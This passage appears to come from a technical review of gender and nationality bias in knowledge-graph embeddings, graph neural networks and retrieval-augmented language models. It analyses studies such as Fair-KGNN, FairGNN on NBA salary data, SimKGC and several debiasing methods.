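Depth seems to increase bias in predictions about people, but more often reduces it in the occupations and salary bands. The first test is the one meant to detect multi-hop bias, so this is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. Each figure is an average of five runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so some of these changes may be random.

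A comparison with DistMult supports the claim better. RGCN adds layers to DistMult's score function, and three-layer RGCN has a larger gap than DistMult alone in nine of 12 cases. Having layers at all may therefore matter more than how many there are. Neither comparison shows amplification in the strict sense, because the study doesn't measure the same gaps in the training data.

In networks of people, too, bias does not simply grow with distance. *k-hop Fairness* (2026) measures bias separately for people one step apart, two steps apart and so on. Bias was highest at one step in every network shown, although some networks had other peaks, such as one at four steps among political blogs.

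### How Fair-KGNN equalises scores

Fair-KGNN, the correction that Chuang and colleagues propose, adds a fairness term to the training loss of RGCN or CompGCN. For an occupation o and a gender s, it multiplies four vectors position by position:

Φ(s) = o × occupation relation × gender relation × s

Summing the entries of Φ(s) would give a DistMult-style score for the two-step path. The study defines an "inclination score" as the difference between the lengths of Φ(male) and Φ(female). Training uses a stricter quantity, the length of Φ(male) − Φ(female), which is never smaller than the inclination score.

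The stricter quantity detects associations that the inclination score misses. Suppose both relations are (1, 1), "male" is (1, 0), "female" is (−1, 0) and "engineer" is (3, 1). Then Φ(male) is (3, 0) and Φ(female) is (−3, 0). Both have length 3, so the inclination score is zero, although the path scores are 3 and −3. The stricter quantity is 6. Chuang and colleagues use inclination scores to show that Fair-KGNN reduces bias for fashion models, politicians and sportspeople, which makes that part of their evidence weak.

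Training could bring the 6 down to zero by giving "male" and "female" the same vector, but the model would then be unable to tell the genders apart. The loss therefore also rewards distance between them:

fairness loss = σ(average length of Φ(male) − Φ(female)) ÷ σ(distance between "male" and "female")

total loss = ordinary loss + μ × fairness loss

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number from zero upwards into one between 0.5 and 1. The weight μ is 0.7, the best of four values tried. In the example, the possible solutions compare as follows:

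| Solution | Difference between paths | Distance between genders | Fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 2 | 1.13 |
| "Male" and "female" become identical | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Engineer" moves to (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.57 |

The last solution prevails, so the genders stay distinct and the occupation stops using the position that separates them. The loss treats every occupation this way, so it pushes "nun" towards neutrality as much as "engineer". Other positions can still carry proxies for gender, such as first names.

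On FB15k-237, the correction reduced the three-layer RGCN's opportunity gap from 0.0531 to 0.0038 in the first test, but only from 0.2492 to 0.1364 in the second. More than half of the gap in predictions about people therefore remained, even though the occupations themselves had become almost neutral by this measure.

### Why audits rarely cover salary

Wikidata has a property for pay, "base salary" (P3618). CityGraph's *base salary (P3618)*, a copy of the definition on a university wiki, describes it as the gross salary of a position or a person, without bonuses. Editors seldom use it. In a University of Freiburg list of Wikidata's most used properties, occupation has 12.6 million statements, gender 10.7 million and citizenship 6.0 million. Base salary isn't on the list, where the last property has 619,615 statements.

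Fewer than 6% of the people in Wikidata would have a salary statement even if every such statement were about a different person. The true share is probably far lower, since the salary property also covers positions.

Other numerical facts are scarce too, although Wikidata has many properties for them. *Wiki-Quantities and Wiki-Measurements* (2025) found 636 quantity properties in use on entries with an English or Simple English Wikipedia article. But the survey *Machine Knowledge* (2020) describes knowledge bases as "notoriously sparse regarding quantities", citing Wikidata, which had several thousand marathon runners but best times for only a few tens of them.

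Embedding models also handle salaries poorly. A model that represents each number as a separate entity treats $5,000,000 and $5,000,001 as unrelated. Grouping salaries into bands solves this, but the bands lose their order, so placing a top earner in the second-highest band counts as no smaller an error than placing that player in the lowest.

### The basketball data

Chuang and colleagues avoided the shortage by building a graph from a table of National Basketball Association (NBA) players in the 2016–17 season. They turned each column into a relation, marked players as US or non-US, and divided salaries into six bands with nearly equal numbers of players.

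Noah Gift published the table on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. Domino Data Lab's *Techniques for Collecting, Prepping, and Plotting Data* (2019), an excerpt from Gift's book, explains how he assembled it. He took the players and their statistics from Basketball Reference and the salaries from ESPN, and added Wikipedia page views and Twitter activity. He dropped 111 players because he had no salary data for them. If these were mostly players on short or minor contracts, the data would under-represent the lowest salaries.

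*Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020), an earlier fairness study, used the same source and connected 403 players through 16,570 Twitter relationships. The larger nationality group was 2.77 times the size of the smaller one, which implies about 296 US and 107 overseas players. About 73% of the links joined players from the same group, compared with the 61% expected if nationality made no difference.

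Chuang and colleagues don't say how many players their graph includes. It has 60,268 triples and 99 relations, which would require at least 609 players if each player had at most one value per relation. Either some relations have several values or repeated triples, or the graph includes players that Dai and Wang left out.

Dai and Wang predicted whether a player earned more than the median. Their method, FairGNN, trains a second network to predict nationality from each player's vector, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail. The method starts with only 50 players whose nationality is known, so a third network estimates nationality for most players.

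| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network without links | 63.6% | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Graph neural network (GCN) | 71.2% | 7.9 | 17.8 |
| FairGNN, built on GCN | 71.1% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Using the links improved accuracy but almost tripled the opportunity gap. This fits the synthetic experiments in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023), where graph neural networks became more biased when more of the links joined members of the same group. But these links join people directly, whereas players in the graph that Chuang and colleagues built connect through shared values, such as the same age or salary band.

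FairGNN's near-zero gaps are less reliable than they look because they depend on few players. Half of the players were used for testing, so if pay were similar in both groups, the test set would have included about 27 overseas players with above-median pay. Classifying one of them differently would change the group's recall by almost 4 points, which is more than the reported gap. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) tested FairGNN on the same basketball data and reported an opportunity gap of 20.00 points, with a spread of 6.94.

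### Results for nationality and salary

The table shows the results for the basketball graph, using three-layer networks. Ranking quality is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a correct answer a score of 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if second, 0.33 if third and so on, then averages these scores.

| Model | Ranking quality | First test, parity | First test, opportunity | Second test, parity | Second test, opportunity |
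|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGCN | 0.2471 | 0.0785 | 0.2407 | 0.1571 | 0.4043 |
| RGCN with Fair-KGNN | 0.2441 | 0.0253 | 0.0128 | 0.0334 | 0.1217 |
| CompGCN | 0.3489 | 0.1357 | 0.2612 | 0.2500 | 0.2583 |
| CompGCN with Fair-KGNN | 0.3460 | 0.0707 | 0.1933 | 0.1255 | 0.2291 |
| DistMult, uncorrected | 0.2231 | 0.0428 | 0.4584 | 0.0214 | 0.0833 |

The correction almost eliminated RGCN's opportunity gap in the first test and hardly changed its ranking quality. It reduced the same gap by only about a quarter for CompGCN, the more accurate model. Uncorrected DistMult had smaller gaps than corrected RGCN in the second test, but a much larger opportunity gap in the first.

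Removing a layer worked about as well as the correction on one measure. The second-test opportunity gap was 0.1128 for uncorrected RGCN with two layers and 0.1217 for the corrected version with three. However, removing the layer lowered ranking quality to 0.2182. In the corrected three-layer version, ranking quality fell to 0.2092 when Chuang and colleagues left out the part of the loss that keeps the nationalities distinct.

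Ranking quality is averaged over the graph's 99 relations, and salary is only one of them, so the average could stay stable even if the corrected models no longer predict salaries well. As in Sasaki's Wikidata extract, a small gap could mean that the model gives nearly everyone the same answer.

This is a serious possibility because there are so few players. Suppose the graph had Dai and Wang's 403 players, with a fifth of the salary facts held back for testing. Each band would have about four non-US and ten US players in the test data. If a model ignored nationality and found 30% of the players in each group, chance alone would produce an average opportunity gap of about 0.22.

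The uncorrected gaps of 0.2407 and 0.2612 are barely above that, while 0.0128 is far below what a model with varied predictions should achieve. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* reports that most graph models it tested on the basketball data ended up predicting only the most common answer. One method in that paper had a parity gap of 0.00 but an accuracy of 38.61%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

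This calculation assumes that the gaps were calculated from yes-or-no predictions about players. If Chuang and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities instead, or calculated the first test differently, chance would have less effect. But the printed figures suggest small counts. All ten parity gaps for the five uncorrected models tested on this graph are within 0.0001 of a multiple of 1/140, which would be unlikely if they were based on fractions of large groups.

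### What the league pays foreign players

Even a reliable gap would describe a model's predictions, and a difference in predicted pay is not evidence that teams pay equally good players differently. Economists test for that by comparing players with similar records. Hill and Groothuis (2016), in *Is There a Wage Premium or Wage Discrimination For Foreign-Born Players*, did so for every NBA season from 1989–90 to 2012–13. These are their averages, counting each player once per season and adjusting pay for inflation:

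| Players | Player-seasons | Salary | Years of experience | Draft position | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the US | 8,486 | $2.03 million | 4.9 | 27 | 9.65 |
| Born abroad, US college | 431 | $2.31 million | 4.8 | 23 | 9.97 |
| Born abroad, no US college | 744 | $2.43 million | 3.3 | 31 | 9.68 |

Foreign-born players earned more on average. Those who had not played for a US college earned more despite having less experience and lower draft positions, which usually mean lower pay. Timing may explain part of the difference, because their number grew from four in the first season to 58 in the last, and average pay may have risen over those years. The basketball graph's single "non-US" category does not separate foreign-born players who had played for a US college from those who had not. It would combine players like Yao Ming, whom a team drafted directly from China,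 with players like Hakeem Olajuwon, who was born in Nigeria and played for the University of Houston.

In all 24 seasons, Hill and Groothuis found higher pay for players with more experience, better performance and earlier draft positions. Together with age, height, race, games played and birthplace, these factors explained between 57% and 72% of the variation in the logarithm of salary. If a model uses performance to predict salary, its predictions could therefore differ by nationality only because the groups differ in performance or experience.

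Studies of whether birthplace itself matters disagree:

- Eschker and colleagues (2004), as Hill and Groothuis report, found that teams overpaid foreign players in 1996–97 and 1997–98. They attributed this to a "winner's curse", in which the team that most overestimates an unfamiliar player makes the highest offer.
- Yang and Lin (2012), in *Is There Salary Discrimination by Nationality in the NBA?*, followed 618 players from 1999–2000 to 2007–08 and found discrimination against foreign players.
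- Hoffer and Freidel (2014), in *Does salary discrimination persist for foreign athletes in the NBA?*, found that foreign-born players earned a premium of about $900,000 in 2010–11.

Hill and Groothuis show how much the estimated link between nationality and salary depends on the method. When they analysed each season separately, foreign-born players without US college experience had a clear pay premium in most seasons up to 1995–96 and again from 2006–07. In 2012–13, they earned about 40% more than US-born players with similar records.

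The second method first estimates the part of a player's pay that changes in experience and performance do not explain, then tests whether birthplace, height, race or draft position explains it. With this method, the premium for these players remained only in the early period. The researchers conclude that there was neither a premium nor discrimination after 1996, and they could not reproduce Yang and Lin's result. That conclusion fits poorly with one estimate, in which foreign-born players with US college experience still had a premium from 2006–07, though the evidence for it was weak.

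A salary difference by nationality may also partly reflect race, because about 80% of the foreign-born players without US college experience were white, compared with 16% of US-born players. *Is there salary discrimination by race and nationality in the NBA?* (2024) therefore divides players into four groups by race and nationality.

Contracts also weaken the link between pay and current performance. A 2016–17 salary may come from a contract signed years earlier, but the basketball data covers performance in that season only. *Wage discrimination in the NBA*, a study of race, used new contracts for free agents (players who can sign with any team) because these better show what determines pay. League-wide rules also limit what a team can offer. A thesis by Justin Winkler, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Immigration doesn’t lower wages for American NBA players* (2016), describes the league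 as having a "rigid salary structure".

A salary table also leaves out players that teams no longer employ. Hill and Groothuis cite their own finding that foreign-born players without US college experience were more likely to leave the league than those with it. If the weaker players left first, average pay would be higher among those who remained, even if teams had treated the whole group badly.

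## Models that combine the graph with text

When Wikidata has no occupation for someone, the opening sentence of that person's Wikipedia biography often states one. TransE and similar models can't use that sentence because they learn only from triples. A link prediction model built on a language model can use it, but it can then learn associations between gender and work from the text as well as from the graph.

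### How a description becomes a prediction

Schwertmann and colleagues compared three graph-only models with SimKGC, which contains two copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. SimKGC answers a query such as (Marie Curie, occupation, ?) as follows:

1. One copy of BERT reads Curie's description and the name of the relation, and turns them into a vector.
2. The other copy reads the description of every candidate tail, such as "physicist", and gives each one a vector.
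3. The model ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the one from step 1.

Training moves the vector from step 1 towards the true tail and away from false ones. The basic variant takes its false tails from other triples in the same batch. An extended variant also uses tails from earlier batches and the head entity.

The descriptions are the openings of English Wikipedia articles, cut off after 50 tokens (words or parts of words). For a person, they usually include the name, nationality and occupation, and sometimes "he" or "she". When a description includes an occupation such as "lawyer", the model can predict it without relying much on gender. Otherwise, it can use the first name and any pronoun as clues, which a graph-only model lacks.

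BERT also learned from a large amount of text before it saw any triples, so it may already link "nurse" with "she". Even a graph with equal rates for men and women would not remove that link. The entity descriptions may be another source of stereotypes. The data had no descriptions for "male" and "female", so Schwertmann and colleagues used Wikipedia's articles on masculinity and femininity, which describe the traits and roles that societies expect of men and women.

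First names also affect the predictions of larger language models. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), language models predicted occupations from biographies with different first names, using more than 3.5 million prompts per model. Recall was higher when the gender suggested by the name matched the occupation's stereotype. The experiment used no graph, so the association must have come from text.

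### Comparing models with and without text

Schwertmann and colleagues took the facts about people in Wikidata5m, added the missing gender facts from a 2022 copy of Wikidata, and drew a random sample of 3.1 million triples. The sampling dropped most of the gender facts. Of the 3,763 occupation facts in the test set, only 1,020 were about someone whose gender was still in the data, and 85% of those were about men.

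They treated the top-ranked tail as the model's prediction and sorted occupations into nine categories, eight for common occupations and one for "other". For each measure, they scored every category separately and averaged the nine scores, so a category with 26 people counts as much as one with 399.

| Model | Uses text | Parity gap | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women |
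|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | No | 0.51 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| DistMult | No | 0.47 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| RotatE | No | 0.32 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| SimKGC, basic | Yes | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| SimKGC, extended | Yes | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The gaps are larger with text on all three measures, but the numbers are weak evidence for Schwertmann and colleagues' conclusion that the text-based models are more biased.

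#### The parity gap

The printed formula for the parity gap compares the share of men whom the model predicts to be, say, lawyers with the share of women. The reported figures can't come from that formula. Each person gets exactly one of nine predictions, so the nine shares for each gender would add up to 1 and average 0.11. The reported averages for TransE are 0.76 for men and 0.24 for women, which together add up to 1. They must therefore be the average shares of men and women among the people predicted to have each occupation.

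This version of the gap depends heavily on the numbers of men and women in the data. In the test data, men outnumber women 85% to 15%, a gap of 0.70. Averaging the gap equally over the nine categories, as was done for the models, gives 0.67. Every model was therefore less skewed than the data, and a model that made no errors would have had the largest gap in the table.

The results for the extended SimKGC show the same thing by occupation:

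| Occupation | Men | Women | Women's share in the data | Women's share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 336 | 63 | 16% | 12% |
| Politician | 274 | 34 | 11% | 15% |
| Lawyer | 72 | 6 | 8% | 12% |
| Writer | 58 | 11 | 16% | 25% |
| Actor | 34 | 13 | 28% | 33% |
| Novelist | 19 | 14 | 42% | 42% |
| Association football player | 31 | 1 | 3% | 8% |
| Poet | 21 | 7 | 25% | 40% |
| Screenwriter | 26 | 0 | 0% | 20% |

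Women make up a larger share of the predictions than of the data for seven of the eight named occupations, and an equal share for novelists. The model seems to have assigned named occupations to some women who belonged in "other". Schwertmann and colleagues suggest that the model predicted "screenwriter" for some women because their descriptions mentioned related work. It is impossible to tell whether these errors follow a stereotype, because the "other" category does not show the women's real occupations.

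#### Models that are wrong for everyone

The graph-only models have almost no precision gap, but their precision is only about 0.04. A model that predicted "other" for all 1,020 people would be right for 336 of the 871 men and 63 of the 149 women. Because it would never predict the other eight categories, its average precision across all nine would be 0.043 for men and 0.047 for women, and its average recall would be 0.111 for both.

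DistMult's figures are almost identical to these, so it probably answered "other" for nearly everyone. If so, its tiny gaps don't show that it is fair, and eight ninths of its parity score depends on the few people to whom it gave a named occupation. TransE and RotatE had even lower recall than a model that always answers "other". Schwertmann and colleagues themselves call the precision and recall of these models dismal.

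#### Higher recall for women

The text-based models identified women's occupations more often than men's. Average recall was 0.41 for women and 0.32 for men in the basic variant, and 0.43 for women and 0.31 for men in the extended one. Schwertmann and colleagues found this surprising because the data has far fewer facts about women.

The gap in average recall may be due to chance, because the test data includes so few women in some occupations. It has one female footballer, so recall for female footballers is either 0 or 1. That one result can change the women's average by 0.11, which is about the size of the whole gap. Each of the six female lawyers can change it by another 0.02. There are no female screenwriters, so women's recall for that occupation is undefined.

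The comparison does show that text makes the model far more accurate. SimKGC ranked the correct tail first for about 60% of all test facts, compared with 32% for TransE. To find out whether text adds gender bias, researchers could swap the names and pronouns in the descriptions, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many predicted occupations change.

### Adding Wikidata to a language model

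SimKGC uses a language model to complete a graph. Developers also use graphs to make language models more factual. Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, tested whether this also makes the models less biased. They compared RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two versions of RoBERTa that incorporate Wikidata.

| Test | Ideal score | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
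|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all groups | 50 | 58.65 | 58.17 | 58.50 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 50 | 60.15 | 59.39 | 54.41 |
| CrowS-Pairs, nationality | 50 | 47.80 | 47.80 | 44.03 |
| StereoSet, all groups | 100 | 67.11 | 65.50 | 66.45 |
| StereoSet, gender | 100 | 60.48 | 68.63 | 70.43 |

CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than a less stereotyped one. The StereoSet score combines a similar comparison with a check that the model doesn't choose nonsensical answers. Kraft and Soulier conclude that adding knowledge doesn't solve the problem, because the overall scores on both tests barely changed.

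Both Wikidata versions did better on gender than that summary suggests. They scored better than RoBERTa in these two tests and in a third, which measures associations between embeddings. Some of the improvements are tiny, such as KEPLER's on CrowS-Pairs, which amounts to two of about 260 sentence pairs. For nationality, CoLAKE moved further from the ideal score, this time by scoring the less stereotyped sentence higher too often.

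Kraft and Soulier also tested factual recall with sentences made from Wikidata triples, such as "Dante was born in ___". The sentences covered ten relations, including occupation, employer and citizenship.

| | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for men | 19.4% | 18.8% | 21.0% |
| Correct for women | 12.7% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

CoLAKE became more accurate for both groups, but the gap remained. So a language model can show less gender stereotyping and still be less accurate about women. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are more useful as evidence that the two problems are separate than as a guide to current systems.

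Other graphs can introduce associations with nationality. Kraft and Soulier describe a study by Melotte and colleagues, who trained language models on common-sense graphs. One model trained on ConceptNet gave unusually negative descriptions of groups including Afghans and Indians, and bias grew with the size of the graph.

Developers can also turn triples into sentences and mix them into ordinary training text. Google did this with KELM, a collection of 15 million sentences based on Wikidata. Kraft and Soulier found that only about 20% of the people in it were women. *Common Corpus* (2025), an open collection of training text, includes all of Wikidata in natural language, covering 300 languages.

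### Looking up facts at the time of the question

Retrieval-augmented generation can also supply a language model with data from a graph while it answers. A search program turns the question into a vector, finds entries with similar vectors, and adds their contents to the prompt. In October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland, the German Wikimedia association, opened the Wikidata Embedding Project, a free service that converts Wikidata statements into vectors developers can search. Researchers already use it, for example in *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026), where a program finds matching entries and then fetches their triples.

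In its announcement, *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), Wikimedia Deutschland says the service can make language models more reliable and equitable, because Wikidata's international volunteers can cover underrepresented topics. The announcement doesn't mention any test for bias.

The effect probably depends on the question. If someone asks what a particular woman does for a living and her entry lists "engineer", the model can repeat the fact without guessing from her gender. If her entry has no occupation, the model has to rely on what it learned from text, including any stereotypes that later stages of training may not have corrected. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that these stages make language models describe people as women more often across occupations, but that the original occupational stereotypes persist. If the request is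 open, such as one for an influential physicist, the search draws on a graph in which only 11% of physicists are women.

In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) tested questions of this open kind, using passages from Wikipedia biographies instead of triples. Each question named an occupation and offered two equally correct answers, a man and a woman in that occupation, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for "philosopher". About 25% of the stored passages were about women, close to their share of people with a recorded gender in Wikidata.

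The table gives the share of questions for which each model chose the woman, calculated from the published bias scores:

| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 37% |
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 10% | 12% |
| Three | 12% | 18% |
| Five | 17% | 26% |

Llama was nearly balanced until it received passages from the skewed store. With a single passage, the skew was much stronger than in the store itself, because the search program amplified it by returning a passage about a man 90% of the time. With five passages, Qwen's answers roughly matched the store. Two other models, Gemma and Mistral, refused nearly every question without retrieval but answered most of them when given a passage, usually choosing the man.

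Zhao and colleagues also varied the gender of the people at each position in the list of passages. The skew in the answers was close to a weighted sum of the skew at each position:

skew of answers = w₁ × skew at position 1 + w₂ × skew at position 2 + … + b

Here b is the part that doesn't depend on the passages. In 17 of 24 settings, which included political as well as gender bias, the formula predicted the results for combinations not used to fit it. Because the researchers changed the passages themselves, the experiment is good evidence that retrieved content causes skewed answers. But the prompt told the models to answer from the context, so a model given only passages about Plato would be expected to choose him.

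Retrieval can also reduce bias. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, gave a Llama model five extracts of general text and measured how strongly it preferred stereotyped wording. Higher scores mean more bias, and these results are for extracts from Wikipedia:

| Type of bias | Direct answer, no retrieval | Direct answer, retrieval | Step-by-step reasoning, no retrieval | Step-by-step reasoning, retrieval |
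|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.11 | 1.66 | 1.85 | 2.52 |
| Nationality | 3.02 | 2.42 | 3.59 | 3.97 |
| Profession | 3.72 | 3.01 | 3.60 | 4.38 |

Retrieval lowered all three scores when the model answered directly, but raised them when it reasoned step by step first. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be random. The lower scores with direct answers are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result. General text may divert a model from a stereotype, whereas a set of mostly male biographies gives it mostly male answers to choose from.

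Neither experiment supplied triples, and both used models far smaller than those behind today's leading assistants. *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in LLMs through Knowledge Graph-Augmented Training* (Kumar, Kumar and Shalini, 2025), a paper by a company's researchers, reports a 15% improvement in demographic parity from using graph data. It doesn't name the graph, so the claim is hard to assess.

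### Factual gender and stereotypes inside a language model

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) presents a test that separates a language model's factual knowledge of gender, such as that a sister is a woman, from stereotypes, such as that a nurse is one. Factual prompts indicate gender through a word such as "sister", an explicit label such as "woman", or a name such as "Mary". Stereotype prompts use an occupation or a trait, such as "nurse" or "nurturing". Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that counting names as factual is debatable.

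Researchers looked for the smallest part of each network that could reproduce at least 80% of its behaviour on a task. The parts used for facts and for stereotypes overlapped heavily. In Llama 3.1 8B, the part that predicted gender from stereotypes could fully reproduce the model's performance at predicting gender from pronouns.

They then found the 50 neurons (individual units of the network) that contributed most to stereotyped predictions in Llama, and switched them off:

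| Average probability of | Stereotype prompts, before | Stereotype prompts, after | Factual prompts, before | Factual prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expected gender | 67.7% | 47.0% | 91.5% | 79.9% |
| The other gender | 28.9% | 23.8% | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| A neutral word | 3.4% | 29.2% | 1.3% | 7.8% |

On the stereotype prompts, the model moved towards neutral words such as "person", but it also assigned a lower probability to a sister being female. Before the change, it gave the correct gender the higher probability on every factual prompt, and afterwards on only about 90% of them. A test with only stereotype prompts would have missed this loss of accuracy. The results come from two fairly small models and only from English, which rarely marks gender in its grammar.

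### Evidence from products

None of these studies traced a skew from a knowledge graph through every step to a product that people use. Kronk calls it well established that biases in knowledge graphs pass directly into AI systems. Das, Soni and colleagues write that they spread to search engines and chatbots, but their AuditLP experiments cover only link prediction. Experiments do support separate steps, showing that changing triples changes an embedding model's scores and that changing retrieved passages changes a language model's answers.

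Kronk also cites an analysis of more than 5,000 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in which Wikipedia content appeared in the answers to 58% of definitional and factual questions. This shows how widely Wikimedia's content is used, but it concerns Wikipedia's text and doesn't measure bias. The false report of Stan Lee's death probably spread from Wikidata to search assistants, but that was a single wrong fact, and a statistical skew may not spread the same way.

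The most direct test would be to run the same product with its usual graph and with an altered one, then compare its answers about men and women or about people from different countries. Outsiders can't do this while companies keep their graphs private. Iliadis and Gonzalez therefore call on companies to let researchers examine how the databases behind consumer products classify people and things.

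## Testing whether a correction has worked

A correction can reduce one measure of bias to zero and still leave a model with worse predictions for women. Developers can easily miss this if they judge a method only by the measure they designed it to reduce. Auditors therefore need other tests, including a recovery test, in which they train a new classifier to predict people's gender or nationality from the corrected embeddings.

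The main corrections for knowledge graph embeddings date from 2019 to 2022. Radstok and colleagues added facts to balance the data, and Fair-KGNN adds a fairness term when training a graph neural network. The methods below are instead meant to remove the sensitive attribute from the embeddings.

### Subtracting a gender direction

Bourli and Pitoura's method, from 2020, starts with finished embeddings and changes only the occupations. If d is the direction from "male" to "female", scaled to length 1, then the new vector for occupation o is:

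new o = o − λ(o · d)d

Setting λ to 1 removes everything that lies along the gender direction, and setting it to 0.5 removes half.

When λ is 1, the projection measure has to be zero. Bourli also reports that the corrected occupations are equally similar to "male" and "female". If the two gender vectors have the same length, the method guarantees this result too, because it makes every occupation vector perpendicular to the difference between them.

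Removing the gender direction from an occupation's vector can leave other traces of gender. Suppose the first number in each vector records gender directly, and the second reflects it indirectly, through first names and colleges. A man is at (1, 1), a woman at (−1, −1) and "engineer" at (2, 3). With a dot-product score, the man gets 5 for engineer and the woman gets −5. Removing the gender direction moves "engineer" to (0, 3), and the scores become 3 and −3. The projection of "engineer" onto the gender direction is now zero, but 60% of the difference in scores remains.

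Some of Bourli's other tests could have shown that the correction didn't work. In one, the model listed the ten people most likely to have each occupation. Bourli then counted the occupations in which the group associated with the job had at least its expected share of the list. The correction reduced this number, but the count can't detect overcorrection. If the lists for occupations associated with women contained no women, the method would get a perfect result.

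Bourli also clustered the occupations in a Freebase extract to check whether the clusters still divided by religion, nationality or ethnicity. With λ at 0.8, the clusters were more balanced, but many were still unfair. This fits a criticism that Kraft and Usbeck attribute to Gonen and Goldberg (2019), that the same technique, when applied to word embeddings, reduces bias only according to its own measure.

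The loss of accuracy was small. With λ at 1, the share of correct answers that TransE ranked in its top ten fell from 76% to 71% for the 40 occupations most associated with a gender.

### Training against a classifier

Adversarial training, the approach behind FairGNN, can also correct embeddings. A filter learns to change each embedding so that a classifier trained alongside it fails to predict the sensitive attribute, while the embedding stays useful for its original task.

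In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) trained a separate filter for each attribute, so that a user could ask a system to ignore any combination of them. They tested the filters on FB15k-237 with TransD, using the three most common type labels, such as "award nominee", as stand-ins for sensitive attributes. After training, they froze the filters and trained new classifiers to recover the attributes. They measured recovery by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random entity with the attribute than to a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

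| FB15k-237 | No correction | A separate model for each attribute | Combined filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the three attributes (AUC) | 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.81 | 0.77, 0.79, 0.81 |
| Average rank of the correct answer | 285 | 320 | 542 |

The combined filters left the type labels fairly easy to recover and almost doubled the average rank of the correct answer, where lower is better. The method worked better on film ratings. The score for recovering users' gender fell from 0.71 to 0.51, though the typical error in predicted ratings rose from 0.87 to 1.01. Bose and Hamilton think the type labels were harder to remove because they are closely related to the facts the model has to predict. Gender could also be hard to remove from a graph where it is strongly associated with occupation.

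Arduini and colleagues applied a filter to finished embeddings of people in DBpedia. Their training rewards the filter for changing each vector as little as possible, so it needs no triples. They trained each embedding model for two different lengths of time and tried two filter settings. These are the accuracies across those runs:

| Embeddings | Gender, before | Gender, after | Occupation, before | Occupation, after |
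|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransH | 67% | 44–54% | 49% | 48–49% |
| TransD | 68% | 50–51% | 49% | 41–44% |

The paper concludes that the filter removes gender information without harming the prediction of occupations. Occupation prediction was unharmed for TransH, but it fell by five to eight points for TransD. After filtering, gender was predicted with 44% accuracy, which is odd because guessing should give about 50%. If that difference is random variation, the 54% in another run may be as well, and the test is too imprecise to detect a small amount of remaining gender information.

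Arduini and colleagues showed that gender became harder to recover from the filtered embeddings, but they did not compare the occupations that the embeddings predict for men and for women. A model could therefore still miss more female engineers than male ones.

### Restoring gender where it is needed

Fisher and colleagues' 2020 method changes how the model is trained, making embeddings neutral to gender by default and adding gender back in selected cases. Bourli objects that removing gender from people's embeddings can do harm when an application needs that information. Adding it back answers this objection, because a model can then use gender for "nun" but not for "engineer".

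The method can fail if the default embeddings still contain proxies for gender, such as first names, because gender can then affect the score for "engineer" even though engineers are not on the list of exceptions. It can also fail if the exceptions are too broad. If developers restored gender for the whole occupation relation to predict nuns correctly, they would also restore it for engineers. An auditor would need to run the recovery test on the default embeddings and check predictions for both listed and unlisted occupations.

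### What another classifier can recover

Whether a recovery test finds anything depends on the classifier. Suppose four people have these embeddings after a correction:

| Person | First number | Second number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Man | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Woman | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Woman | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The average man and the average woman are both at (0, 0), so there is no gender direction left to subtract. A linear classifier, which divides the points with a straight line, can classify at most three of the four people correctly, while a classifier that can multiply each person's two numbers gets all four right.

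Methods that remove a direction protect only against linear classifiers (*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, 2026), and only on the data used to calculate the correction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows that the error on new data grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of people. A correction calculated from an extract of a few thousand people may therefore fail for people whom editors add later.

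Adversarial training can also fail because its classifier has to keep adapting to a changing filter, whereas a new classifier can train on fixed embeddings for as long as it needs. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) reports an experiment on text in which new classifiers beat the ones used in training by 5 points for race, 8 for gender and 7 for age. Making the training classifier larger reduced the leak for age but hardly changed it for gender, and race became slightly easier to recover.

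The new classifier does not need to be powerful. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) used logistic regression, a simple linear method, to recover considerable information after adversarial training.

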